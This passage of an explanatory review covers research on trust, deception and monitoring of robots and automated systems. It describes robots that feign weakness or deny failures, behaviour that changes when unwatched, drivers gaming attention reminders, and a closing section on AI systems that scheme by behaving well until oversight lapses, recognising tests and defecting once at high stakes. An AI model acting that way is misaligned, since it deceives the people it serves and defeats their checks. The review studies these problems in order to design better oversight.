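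Mun and colleagues built a controller for an automated car that has to merge repeatedly into another driver's lane. The controller estimates whether the driver expects the car to yield. It has a trust mode, in which the car is predictable and accommodating, and an influence mode, in which the car keeps the driver unsure whether it will yield. An adaptive version switches to influence mode when fewer than 60% of the car's last five merges have succeeded, or when the driver seems confident that the car will yield.

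Thirty people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive against all three versions in a simulator, with 20 merges for each.

| Median rating, from 1 to 7 | Trust mode | Adaptive | Influence mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that the car would behave safely | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |

In trust mode, people increasingly sped up and blocked the car. They gave way more to the adaptive car and the one that was always in influence mode, with no reliable difference between the two. People trusted the adaptive car more than the other, but its median trust rating of 3 was still below the middle of the scale. Sustained influence reduced trust considerably even with the compromise.

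In a separate simulation without people, a predictably assertive car gained no more influence than one in trust mode. Mun and colleagues conclude that influence depends on unpredictability rather than on whether drivers think the car is assertive. But they programmed the simulated drivers to become cautious when uncertain, so the simulation can't show that real drivers would ignore a predictably assertive car.

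The drivers were also sharing a road with the car, not supervising it. Unpredictability would do more damage in supervision, because if a robot sometimes behaves strangely as a tactic, its supervisor can't easily tell when strange behaviour means something has gone wrong.

### When shaping trust becomes manipulation

Any robot that performs well in front of people affects their trust, so influencing trust isn't enough to make a robot manipulative. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* that robots should promote trust that matches their skills. By that standard, a robot shouldn't make itself seem safer than it is, but it can still drop bottles on purpose, because this brings trust closer to its real ability with the glass.

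How the robot changes trust also matters. One useful test is whether the method would still work if the person knew why the robot was using it. Moving the bottles first would still work, because a successful lift is evidence of skill whatever the reason for the order. Dropping them on purpose would not, since nobody who knew the drops were deliberate would take them as evidence of clumsiness.

*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) gives a clearer case of manipulation, because the robot gains at the person's expense. In its hypothetical example, a robot and a person set a table together. Each wants more plates on the table but would rather the other carried them. The robot can easily carry two plates at a time, but it brings only one. The person concludes that carrying plates is hard for the robot and fetches two herself.

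| | Robot carries all the plates | Robot pretends to struggle |
|---|---|---|
| Plates on the table | 4 | 3 |
| Robot's score | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Person's score | 4 | 2 |

The robot gains 0.4 points from the pretence, and the person loses 2. The robot deceived her because its aims differed from hers and it predicted how she would interpret its actions, not because anyone had programmed it to deceive. In the same example, the robot did not fool a person who already had good reason to think it found carrying easy and who knew it might mislead her. Losey and Sadigh suggest that such behaviour could help people who rely too much on an assistive robot. That may sometimes be true, but the robot could instead ask them to do more, which would let them refuse.

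Rewarding a robot for trust can create the same problem even when the robot has no selfish aim. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimated how people responded to what a delivery robot told them after it failed. A long explanation worked best for rebuilding trust that was already low, but denial worked best for preventing a loss of trust. The researchers plan to use the model to find the best policy for managing trust. If that policy aimed only to keep trust high, it could well include denying failures. Guo, Yang and Shi's bonus avoids this in their simulation, where the robot can earn trust only by giving advice that turns out to be right. A real robot has other ways to earn trust.

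Trust-aware planning is harder to judge. The robot doesn't lie, and if its map is correct, the supervisor gets her deliveries sooner. But it follows the expected route partly so that she will stop watching, and then takes a route she would not have allowed. If she knew this, she would have good reason to keep checking. The hospital could remove most of this objection by having the robot tell her about the service corridor before using it. She could then watch a few runs and decide how much to trust it on that route.

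## Random checks on a robot that may behave differently when unwatched

If a robot behaves differently when nobody is watching, its good behavior on checked runs is poor evidence about the unchecked ones. Trust-aware planning already produces a mild form of this, since the robot takes the route its supervisor expects while she is watching and switches to another when she stops. If the other route could do damage, she needs to check often enough that the robot has no reason to choose it, even on the runs she skips.

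### Coffee and a parcel on one tray

*To Monitor Or Not* (Sengupta, Zahedi and Kambhampati, 2019) treats this problem as a game. A robot must bring an office worker a coffee from the kitchen and a parcel from reception. It can make two trips, which is safe, or carry both on one tray, which saves a trip but might spill coffee on the parcel. Its supervisor can inspect the plan before the robot sets off, watch the delivery, or do neither. If she sees a plan she considers unsafe, she stops it.

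The robot may work for several supervisors, or a company may rent it out, so its planner counts costs that this supervisor doesn't share. The robot isn't malicious, and it prefers a plan only in the sense that its planner has calculated a lower expected cost for that plan.

The costs below apply when the supervisor objects to the shared tray.

| | She inspects the plan | She watches the delivery | She does neither |
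|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's cost, two trips | 17.80 | 17.80 | 17.80 |
| Robot's cost, one tray | 23.54 | 26.54 | 13.54 |
| Supervisor's cost, two trips | 0.95 | 8.00 | 0 |
| Supervisor's cost, one tray | 1.84 | 9.50 | 20 |

The robot's costs cover planning and driving, plus a penalty of 20 if the supervisor stops it. Her costs cover the time she spends looking and the trouble of stopping the robot. An unsafe delivery that goes through while she isn't looking adds 20 to her costs, because she is responsible for it.

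### Why neither trust nor constant watching is stable

In a Nash equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. No fixed pair of choices in this table meets that condition.

1. If the supervisor never checks, the robot saves 4.26 by using one tray.
2. If the robot uses one tray, she should inspect its plans, which cuts her cost from 20 to 1.84.
3. If she always inspects, the robot should make two trips, because a stop would cost it 5.74 more.
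4. If the robot always makes two trips, her inspections are wasted and she should give them up, which leads back to the first step.

The game does have an equilibrium in which both sides choose at random. With these costs, the supervisor inspects about 43% of the plans, and the robot takes the risky plan of using one tray about 5% of the time. A robot making twenty deliveries a day would make about one risky delivery a day. Sengupta and colleagues reject such a solution because a robot that sometimes takes the risky plan can't guarantee safety.

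### The trust boundary

They look instead for a check probability at which the robot always prefers the safe plan. Suppose the supervisor watches each delivery with probability q. By using one tray, the robot saves 4.26 if she isn't watching and loses 8.74 if she is. The safe plan is better for the robot when

q × 8.74 > (1 − q) × 4.26

which means that q must be above 4.26/13, or about 0.33. This is the trust boundary. If she watches a little more than one delivery in three, chosen at random, the robot makes two trips every time.

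Inspecting plans requires more frequent checks. The robot loses only 5.74 if she rejects its plan, because it hasn't yet driven anywhere, so she has to inspect more than 4.26/10 of the plans, or about 43%. This is still much cheaper for her, since reading a plan costs 0.95 and watching a delivery costs 8. At the boundary, inspection costs her an average of 0.40 per delivery and watching costs 2.62. She could also combine the two, as long as

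10 × (chance of inspecting) + 13 × (chance of watching) > 4.26

but with these costs, any watching only adds to the bill.

Sengupta and colleagues assume that the robot always carries out the plan it shows, so inspecting the plan works. If the robot might carry out a different plan, the supervisor has to watch at least some deliveries.

Even at the boundary, she will be tempted to stop checking. Once the robot always makes two trips, every check finds nothing wrong, and skipping the next one would save her time. The arrangement works only if she commits to the checks in advance and the robot's planner takes them into account. A hospital could use a random number generator to choose the runs, so that she doesn't skip checks on busy afternoons and the robot can't predict which runs she will see.

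### What the required rate depends on

The required rate of watching depends heavily on the assumed penalty of 20. A penalty of 40 would lower the rate from 33% to 13%. With a penalty of 10, no rate would be high enough, because a robot that has been stopped in this game doesn't have to finish the job, and a failed attempt with one tray would leave it better off than two successful trips.

The supervisor must also recognise the unsafe plan when she sees it. If she notices only 70% of shared trays, she has to watch 47% of deliveries instead of 33%.

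A more serious difficulty is that the robot may not know what its supervisor objects to. In the example, one of two possible supervisors thinks that a shared tray is fine. The boundary of 0.33 uses the full penalty, which assumes the robot is certain that it works for the one who objects. If the robot considers the two equally likely, it expects only half of the checks to end in a stop. The required rates then double, to 66% for watching and 85% for inspecting. If it thinks that fewer than about a third of supervisors would object, even constant watching won't make it prefer the safe plan. A supervisor who tells the robot clearly what she won't accept can therefore check it much less often.

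A hospital that writes the robot's objectives itself can simply forbid shared trays. The game is more useful when the objectives belong to somebody else, such as a rental company that wants to save battery power, or when the robot has learned its behaviour from rewards and nobody is sure what it will do unsupervised.

### Choosing how long to watch

Sengupta and colleagues asked 32 engineering graduate students to imagine supervising the robot for an hour. Each student divided the hour between watching the robot and grading exam papers for pay. The students saw the payoffs and knew that the robot might take the risky plan if they watched too little. They made this choice five times and learned their score each time. The best choice was to watch for just under 20 minutes.

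In the first round, only five students came close to this. Eighteen watched for longer than necessary, giving up pay to make sure that the robot behaved safely. The other nine graded for too long and ended up with less because the robot's risky plan failed. By the last two rounds, most choices were near the boundary, and very few students watched for less than a quarter of the hour or more than 70% of it. When the researchers asked the students whether they would follow software that calculated the best strategy, 24 of the 31 who answered said yes.

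Students learned partly by trial and error, which does little harm in a game, but in a hospital each error is an unsafe delivery. Some who had done well kept trying to watch the robot a little less, and lost heavily when it switched plans. Near the point where the robot switches, a small reduction in monitoring can suddenly change its behaviour, so a real supervisor should probably monitor somewhat more than the minimum.

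The study shows that people can learn roughly how much to monitor when they know the payoffs and get quick feedback, but not that they would check at random. A supervisor who watched for the first 20 minutes of every hour would meet the target exactly, but a robot that learned this pattern could behave differently for the other 40.

### Trusters and exploiters

The robot in this game makes each choice separately and gains nothing from a good reputation. Sengupta and colleagues end with the worry that, over repeated tasks, a robot might behave safely until its supervisor stops watching and then break her trust when the stakes are high. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) studies a simple version of this behaviour.

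The model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each earns 1, and if neither does, each earns 0. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Finding out what the other player did costs 0.25. The two play for an average of 50 rounds, using one of these strategies.

- A truster checks every round at first and copies the other player's last move. After three good rounds, which is the trust threshold, she always cooperates and checks only with probability p. If she catches a defection, she goes back to checking every round.
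- An exploiter cooperates until it reaches the same threshold, then always defects.
- A tit-for-tat player copies the other's last move and checks every round.
- Two simpler types always cooperate or always defect, and never check.

Once trusted, an exploiter profits in every round until the truster's first check, including the round in which she catches it. It is certain to profit in the first round after the threshold, has a 1 − p chance of still doing so in the second, and so on. With r rounds in all and a threshold of θ, the expected number of profitable rounds is

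(1 − (1 − p)^(r − θ)) / p

For 50 rounds and a threshold of three, this gives the following results.

| Check probability p | Rounds of undeterred defection | Exploiter's earnings from them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 9.9 | 20 |
| 0.04 | 21.3 | 43 |

If it had kept cooperating, the exploiter would have earned 47 over the same rounds. Exploiting a truster therefore earns less than cooperating at all of these rates, although at 0.04 it comes close. It earns more only when p falls below about one in 29. That threshold is much lower than the one in three in the delivery game, because an exploiter that gets caught loses the benefits of every later round. In a relationship of 20 rounds, it has less to lose, so the truster has to check about one round in ten.

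### When trust survives

In simulations by Han and colleagues, 100 players meet in pairs and tend to copy strategies that earn more. Occasionally, a player switches to a new strategy at random. The researchers then calculate how much of the time the whole population uses each strategy.

With p at 0.25, trusters are the most common type as long as a check lowers a player's payoff by no more than about 0.3. If checks don't lower the payoff at all, tit-for-tat does just as well. As the reduction grows, tit-for-tat players lose the most because they check every round. When the reduction is very large, players who always defect take over.

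Trusters also have to keep checking. If they check too rarely, tit-for-tat does best when checking takes little effort, exploiters do best when it takes moderate effort, and unconditional defectors do best when it takes a lot. Trusters usually do best at an intermediate rate of checking, because a supervisor who checks more often wastes effort and one who checks less often leaves exploiters unchecked for too long.

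Exploiters can spread even though each would earn more by cooperating with a truster. When two exploiters meet, they cooperate for three rounds and then both defect, and each earns 2.25 after the cost of checking. A truster who meets an exploiter ends with −12.5 when p is 0.25. It is therefore hard for trusters to return once most players are exploiters.

The truster's loss may be unrealistically large, though, because she keeps checking a partner she already knows to be an exploiter, whereas a hospital that caught its robot cheating would send it back to the manufacturer. Of the 12.5 points she loses overall, these checks account for 10.75 and the four bad rounds for 4, offset by the 2.25 she earns in the first three good rounds.

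High stakes favour exploiters if the relationship is short. To raise the stakes, Han and colleagues multiply all the payoffs except the cost of a check. In games averaging 20 rounds, trusters do best at medium stakes. When the stakes are a thousand times higher than in the basic game, exploiters dominate and trusters almost disappear. The researchers explain that one successful defection is then worth so much that a short relationship can't make up for it. In longer games, trusters remain the most common type even at high stakes.

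Two features of the model probably contribute to this result. The truster checks a quarter of the time whatever the stakes are, but a sensible supervisor would check the insulin more often than the linen. Imitation also depends on the difference in payoffs, so higher stakes make players almost always copy the better strategy, which leaves trusters fewer chances to recover by luck. The simulation is a good reason not to use the same check rate for important work as for routine work, but it doesn't show that trust must fail when the stakes are high.

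The exploiter also has an unfair advantage because it knows exactly when the truster stops checking every round. Han and colleagues call this the worst case for trusters and advise against revealing this threshold.

### Honest mistakes

Perret and colleagues extended the model to players who sometimes do the wrong thing by accident. Two tit-for-tat players can retaliate against each other for many rounds after a single mistake. Trusters often avoid this because they miss mistakes in the rounds they don't check. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust-based strategies increased cooperation the most when players made mistakes 2% to 3% of the time.

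This benefit depends on the mistake being harmless enough to overlook. A supervisor who doesn't notice a late tray of linen avoids a pointless argument, but a patient who is given the wrong medicine still gets it whether or not the supervisor checks. When the truster in the model does catch a mistake, she can't tell whether it was an accident or exploitation. She never trusts that partner again, although Perret and colleagues acknowledge that people do rebuild trust.

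The study also covered games with less temptation to cheat, such as the stag hunt, in which a player does best by cooperating if the other player does too. When players could make mistakes, lowering the check probability from 0.25 to 0.04 increased cooperation in these games but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma. The right amount of checking therefore depends on how much the robot, or the company behind it, stands to gain from cheating.

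### Users and AI developers

A supervisor and the company that supplies her robot have different options, unlike the two players in the prisoner's dilemma. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and developers as separate roles. Developers offer either a safe product, which costs them extra, or an unsafe one, which may bring a penalty. Users can always adopt the product, never adopt it, or check it every round and stop using it if it is unsafe. Two other types of user check less often, one after three good rounds and the other after three bad ones.

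The model has three simple long-run outcomes.

- Nobody uses the product, and developers make it unsafe. This is stable if unsafe products harm users overall.
- Everyone uses an unsafe product. This is stable if it still does users some good and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Everyone uses a safe product. This is stable if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

In the third outcome, users adopt the product without checking it, so the penalty alone keeps it safe. Trust-based users don't change which outcomes are stable, but they affect which one the population reaches.

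Checks matter more when the penalty is weak. In one set of simulations, safety costs the developer 0.5 and the penalty is only 0.1. When checks cost little, developers soon make their products safe despite the weak penalty. At a cost of 0.5 per check, behavior cycles: users stop checking because products are safe, developers then cut corners, and users start checking again. At a cost of 1, users adopt the product without checking, developers exploit this, and users eventually stop using it.

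A few vigilant users can have a large effect because an unsafe developer earns far less from users who leave early. Over a ten-round relationship, a safe developer earns an average of 3.5 per round from any user who adopts. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from a user who never checks, but only 0.39 from one who leaves after the first round. If every user at least tries the product, safety is more profitable when more than about 11% of them check from the start. Checking lowers the payoff of the users who do it but benefits all the others, so everyone has a reason to leave it to somebody else.

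The researchers repeated the test with software agents that learned by trial and error, and safe development persisted at higher monitoring costs than before. The agents kept trying different strategies, so a few users always continued to check. When users experimented more, 56% of developers remained safe at a cost of 2 per check. When the agents learned faster, users dropped the careful strategies sooner, and all developers became unsafe at a cost of 1.5.

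Bashir and colleagues conclude that regulators should make AI systems easier to check and impose meaningful penalties, which fits their results. But the developers in their model are either safe or unsafe throughout, and none waits to gain users' trust before cutting corners. A user who has seen three good rounds could therefore stop checking and lose nothing. The model supports checks at the start of a relationship, but it can't show how often to check later. Han and colleagues' exploiter is more useful for that question.

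### What people do when checking costs money

In *Trust, but verify?*, Goeschl and Jarke (2014) tested how people check a partner who might cheat them. They paired 152 people for 12 rounds of a game. In each round, an investor could take a safe 15 tokens or trust the partner. A fair partner gave the investor 30 tokens and kept 25, while an unfair one gave 5 and kept 50.

Some investors learned automatically what their partner had done. Others had to ask, which was either free or cost 5 tokens, a third of what they would gain from a fair partner. Partners knew that investors could check but never found out whether they had.

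| | Automatic | Free checks | Paid checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Rounds in which investors trusted | 63.9% | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| Trusting rounds that they checked | all | all | 46.9% |
| Joint earnings per round | 46.0 | 47.3 | 46.0 |

People who had to pay for checks trusted about as often as the others, but with less than half the information. They checked mostly in early rounds and only occasionally later, much like the trusters in the simulations. Joint earnings were also similar, although partners received a larger share when checks cost money.

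With so few pairs, the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect of cost on trust. Checking may also have declined for a reason other than growing trust. Everyone knew that the game would end after 12 rounds, and information is worth less when fewer rounds remain in which to use it. Even an investor whose trust never changed would have had good reason to check mainly at the start.

Goeschl and Jarke also describe a field experiment by Nagin and colleagues, who varied how often a company audited the sales figures of its call-centre staff. Employees generally cheated more when audits became less likely, as the games predict, but a significant share stayed just as honest. Auditing everyone as often as the least honest employee requires would therefore waste effort on many of the others, though a manager may not know which ones. A hospital that gets robots from several suppliers faces the same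 problem.

### Checks that the other side can see coming

In Goeschl and Jarke's game, nobody could tell which rounds the investor was checking. Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang (2018), in *How Monitoring Influences Trust*, studied what happens when people can tell. One player passed points to a partner, the points were multiplied, and the partner decided how many to return. In some versions of the game, partners knew in advance whether the first player would see their decision in that round.

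Partners behaved well in rounds they knew would be visible and took advantage of the first players in rounds they knew would be hidden. The first players didn't expect this. They took the good behaviour they saw as a sign that the partner was trustworthy, then trusted the partner too much in the hidden rounds.

Schweitzer and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is good behaviour when the other side can see and punish lapses, from trustworthiness, which is good behaviour when the other side can't see. An announced inspection measures only compliance. If a hospital always audits its robots on the first Monday of the month, a year of clean audits is evidence only of how they behave on those days. Hidden random checks deter bad behaviour on every run. The checked runs are also a fair sample of the rest, so the supervisor can use them to estimate how the robot behaves when she isn't watching.

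People sometimes take into account the effect of being watched. Schweitzer and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment by Strickland in which participants supervised two fictitious workers who did similar work, and put more trust in the one they had monitored less. They seem to have reasoned that the more closely monitored worker might have behaved well only because of the monitoring. This inference is sensible, but it means a closely supervised robot can't earn trust. The supervisor has to leave it alone sometimes and find out afterwards what it did.

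### One act that nobody can undo

Random checks work best against small gains that a robot can make repeatedly. If a supervisor watches one delivery in three at random, and the robot uses a shared tray on ten deliveries, there is about a 2% chance that she will miss all ten. If the robot does it only once, she will probably miss it. That hardly matters if the result is a spilled coffee, but it would matter a great deal if a single act could kill a patient.

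She also has to check more often when the robot gains more from an unsafe act. If one unsafe act saved the robot 100 instead of 4.26, and it still lost 8.74 when caught, she would have to watch 92% of its runs. If the act also put the robot beyond her control, she couldn't impose the penalty, so checking afterwards wouldn't deter it. In these cases, she has to inspect every plan before the robot can act on it, or make sure the robot can't carry out the act.

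In Han and colleagues' repeated-game model, an exploiter takes at most one point per round from the truster, who can always stop cooperating once she finds out. Their result that occasional checks are enough therefore applies only to losses she can survive and learn from.

### AI systems that wait for less oversight

Perret and colleagues connect their exploiter to scheming, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals during training but pursues other goals after deployment, when people no longer monitor it closely. The cost of a check corresponds to the cost of auditing the system. They suggest adapting the model to experiments on AI control, in which one team tries to get harmful actions past another team's safeguards. The adapted model could help developers decide how often to audit.

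The comparison is useful, but a scheming system could be much harder to catch than the exploiter. The exploiter defects in every round once the truster relaxes, so checking one round in four catches it after about four rounds. A system that planned ahead could behave well for thousands of tasks and defect only once, when the stakes were highest. Audits before then would correctly find no defection, and each one would lead people to trust the system more.

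The exploiter also can't tell which rounds the truster is checking. An AI system that can recognise a test is in the same position as the partners who knew which rounds were visible. By running more tests of the same kind, developers would learn more about how it complies when tested but nothing about how it behaves in real use. To deter such a system, they would have to check real tasks, chosen at random, and leave no sign of which ones they were checking.

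## Ways to keep monitoring in line with a robot's reliability

A hospital can work out how often supervisors should check a robot, but supervisors may still check less as months pass without an error. The hospital could train them, remind them to check, or change the robot's messages after a failure. Researchers have tried all of these, but they often judged success by asking people how much they trusted the machine. Trust and monitoring are only loosely related, so better ratings don't show that supervision improved. Stronger evidence would be that people checked more when they had reason to, or caught more of the machine's failures.

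### Practising with a machine that fails

Training provides some of the clearest evidence of this kind. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system like the one in the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey. Its automatic aid raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The students could check the system themselves by opening its readings, but they had two other small tasks to do at the same time.

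The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. Half of them trained with an aid that raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the other half trained with one that caught all ten. Everyone then ran the system for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
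|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before the first nine faults | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Students who overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |

After a single missed alarm during the test, the students who had only received a warning did almost as well as the others. The advantage of including failures in training is that people get this experience before an overlooked error can do harm, such as a mistake with a hospital patient's insulin.

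Each group had only about a dozen students. The test came on the same day as the training, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last for months. It's also unclear whether checking more readings explains the better detection, because students who caught the first missed fault had not opened reliably more readings earlier in the test than those who overlooked it.

The training didn't make students more careful about the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of all students accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training verified later ones more thoroughly, but they didn't check more often while the aid was reporting no fault. A hospital would therefore need to stage each kind of failure it wants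 supervisors to catch. The robot could take an empty tray to the wrong ward in one exercise and report a delivery it never made in another.

Thorough checking does not always catch an error. About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that could have shown it was wrong.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic about training. It concludes that simple practice can't overcome complacency, and that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice or fail to act because it raised no alarm. But practising with a machine that fails is different from practising with one that works, and the experiment showed only a reduction in missed faults.

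Staged failures could also make supervisors check too much. An aid that misses two faults in ten is far less reliable than a delivery robot that errs once in 50 runs, so the hospital should tell trainees the robot's real error rate as well.

### Explaining how the machine works

Explaining a machine's limits takes less effort than staging failures, but there is less evidence that explanations improve monitoring. Researchers found that trust dipped only briefly after an automated car asked the driver to take over. They also tested whether information could prevent a similar dip after a malfunction.

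Their second simulator experiment had 47 participants. Beforehand, some learned that reflections from large white surfaces could interfere with the car's sensors and make it pull over, and they experienced such a stop. When the car malfunctioned later, their average trust hardly changed, from 5.75 to 5.67 on a seven-point scale. Among participants without this preparation, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 and then recovered.

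Steady trust is reasonable here, because a driver who expects an occasional stop learns little from seeing one. But the researchers measured only ratings, so we don't know whether the prepared drivers supervised the car any better. A dip in trust might be useful if it makes people watch the road more. In Manchon and colleagues' simulator study, people did so for a while after hazards made the car brake hard.

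In an experiment published in 2026, researchers in Japan recorded where people looked. They gave each of 55 people one of three briefings before a 15-minute automated drive. One contained only minimal instructions, another explained how the car's cameras sense its surroundings, and the third focused on the conditions in which the system might fail. Trust rose over the session in all three groups, and the briefing did not reliably affect how much it rose.

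People who had learned about the cameras spent more time looking at the car's status display. They also took over faster when the car asked them to, with a median of 2.1 seconds, compared with 2.8 for people who had learned about the car's limits. The group with minimal instructions took 2.7 seconds, but the difference between this group and the camera group could be due to chance. None of the briefings reliably changed how people scanned the road and mirrors.

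These benefits are modest. The researchers analysed people's gaze during only 24 seconds of the drive, and the car sounded an alert before the takeover, so the experiment didn't test whether drivers would notice a failure on their own. People whose trust rose more also reported more mind-wandering, although the correlation was weak (0.30). A short talk on how a delivery robot recognises lifts might help a supervisor read its status screen, but it probably wouldn't stop her from checking the robot less as her trust grew.

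### Reminders that drivers learned to time

Many partly automated cars remind inattentive drivers to supervise them. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond to these reminders over a month. Their 14 volunteers, 12 of them men, had never used partial automation before and drove a Tesla for the study.

The car used small turning forces on the steering wheel to infer that the driver was paying attention. If it detected none for a while, the display flashed a light and showed a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, the car began to beep. As a last resort, it slowed down and locked her out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

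The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) ran the study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and summarised the results in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). The drivers triggered 3,858 alerts in a little over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, but the rate at which they escalated fell by 64%.

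Escalations fell because the drivers had learned how quickly they needed to respond, not because they had become more attentive. Around the alerts, they increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and kept both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner after an alert ended. The size of the fall is uncertain, since only 72 alerts escalated in the whole study and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts.

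The researchers coded the drivers' behaviour only from ten seconds before each alert sequence to ten seconds after it, so the study didn't measure how attentive drivers were for the rest of the drive. It also had no comparison group without reminders, and drivers in such a group might have been even less attentive. About half the alerts came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so some drivers may have learned to treat them as a nuisance rather than a warning.

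IIHS also describes a study of 29 Volvo drivers, in which one group drove after an update to the car's attention reminders. That group still spent more than 30% of its time on other activities while using the automation. But the researchers had recruited people who drove on highways more often for that group, so comparing it with earlier groups isn't a fair test of the new reminders.

Any fixed schedule of prompts can fail to keep people monitoring a robot if they can respond without looking at it. Suppose a hospital screen asks the supervisor every half hour to confirm that the robot is working properly. She can press the button each time and ignore the robot between prompts. Even a complete record of confirmations would not be evidence that she had checked the robot.

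A prompt meant to keep a supervisor attentive would work better if she could answer it only by looking. The screen could show a picture from the robot's camera and ask whether the robot is at the right lift. Her answers to an occasional picture of the wrong lift would show whether she was paying attention. Unpredictable timing makes random checks on a robot effective, but it wouldn't make the supervisor watch between prompts, because she can always tell when one has appeared and can simply wait for the next.

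Another possibility is to have people keep doing part of the task. Some cars let the driver make small steering adjustments without switching off the automation. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, people with such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. The result is promising, but it is based on what people said they would do. Drivers can also look at their phones while their hands are on the wheel.

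### What a robot can say after a failure

Trust repair means trying to restore a person's trust after a failure, for instance with an apology or an explanation. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* estimates the effects of different messages from an online experiment set in a hospital. The analysis covers 16 people, who each decided 60 times whether to send a delivery robot by itself or steer it by hand. They also had to count coloured shapes, which stood for sorting medicine.

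The robot succeeded on 75% of the deliveries it made alone. After a failure, it gave one of four messages:

- a short explanation, such as that it had mixed up the room numbers;
- a long explanation, such as that a smudge on its camera had confused it and a staff member had since cleaned the lens;
- an apology with a promise that the mistake wouldn't happen again;
- a denial, such as that nobody had been there to receive the delivery.

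The researchers analysed the choices with an input-output hidden Markov model. Trust is the hidden state, which is either low or high. The output is the person's choice, for each delivery, to send the robot or steer it. The inputs are events that may change the person's trust, including that choice, the result of the delivery and the robot's message.

1. It starts with a probability that her trust is high.
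2. It uses this probability and the difficulty of the delivery to predict her choice. With high trust, she always sends the robot to a single room and sends it on 91% of deliveries to several rooms. With low trust, the figures are 51% and 46%.
3. It takes her actual choice, the result and any message, and calculates the probability that her trust will be high before the next delivery.

The researchers fitted the model by searching for the probabilities that best explained everyone's choices. This gave the following estimates.

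| What happened | Chance that low trust became high | Chance that high trust stayed high |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 21% | 100% |
| Robot failed, short explanation | 0% | 83% |
| Robot failed, long explanation | 10% | 74% |
| Robot failed, apology and promise | 4% | 67% |
| Robot failed, denial | 0% | 88% |
| Person steered by hand | 0% | 14% |

One success was about twice as likely to repair low trust as a long explanation, the most effective message. By these estimates, a person with low trust would have about a 51% chance of regaining high trust after three successes in a row.

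With only 16 people, the difference between 10% and 4% could easily be due to chance. Each trial also introduced a robot with a different name, so the experiment shows how a message from one robot affected people's willingness to send another. They may treat the same robot differently after it fails. The model's estimates of trust rose with people's own ratings, which supports calling the hidden state trust. But people learned about every failure automatically, so the experiment measured reliance and can't show whether any message changed how closely they would monitor a robot.

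*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) tested a four-legged robot's apology in two tasks based on construction work. For 30 participants, the robot delivered building materials in one task and counted bricks in the other. After a failure, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This restored 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery came from questionnaire items about interaction and communication, while ratings of the robot's competence recovered only partly.

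Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, describe mixed results in the wider research on trust repair. Apologies tend to work better soon after a failure, and explanations work less well when the failure is severe. Trust is even harder to repair after repeated failures. In a 240-person experiment by Esterwood and Robert, no repair strategy fully restored trust after a robot made three errors.

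### When restoring trust does harm

It may be a good thing that messages can't fully restore trust after repeated errors. A robot that errs on average once in 50 runs has less than a one in a thousand chance of making three or more errors in its first ten. A supervisor who sees this should conclude that the robot is probably much less reliable than she thought. If an apology restores her trust and she goes back to occasional checks, she will be checking too rarely for a robot that errs this often and will miss more errors.

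The online delivery experiment gives an example of misplaced trust. People earned 50 points when the robot succeeded, lost 100 when it failed and earned 30 when they steered it themselves. At a success rate of 75%, sending the robot earned an average of only 12.5 points. Sending it would have earned more than steering only if it succeeded more than 87% of the time. Steering took time and effort that weren't included in the points, so people may have had other reasons to send the robot. But a message that made them send it more often lowered the score they were supposed to maximise.

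The long explanations were the most effective repair messages, but they were also misleading. They said that someone had fixed the problem or was fixing it, yet the robot's success rate stayed the same throughout.

The estimates also show that a robot designed to maximise trust could gain by denying its failures. For a robot that makes only single-room deliveries, the estimated probabilities imply that a person's trust would be high about 73% of the time if the robot denied every failure, compared with 59% if it always gave a long explanation. Denial does better because it preserves high trust so well, even though it never repairs low trust. The researchers advise against denials that deceive people or shift blame from a robot that is at fault, but they see no ethical problem with a true denial.

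A message is more useful if it contains evidence about how the robot will perform on the next run. An apology contains almost none. A maintenance record showing that someone cleaned the camera is better, although the smudge may not have caused the failures. The robot could therefore ask the supervisor to check its next 20 deliveries. If it had been failing one run in four and the cleaning made no difference, it would have about a 0.3% chance of completing all 20 without an error. Twenty runs without an error would give her a good reason to relax her checks again, though not to assume that the robot will never fail.

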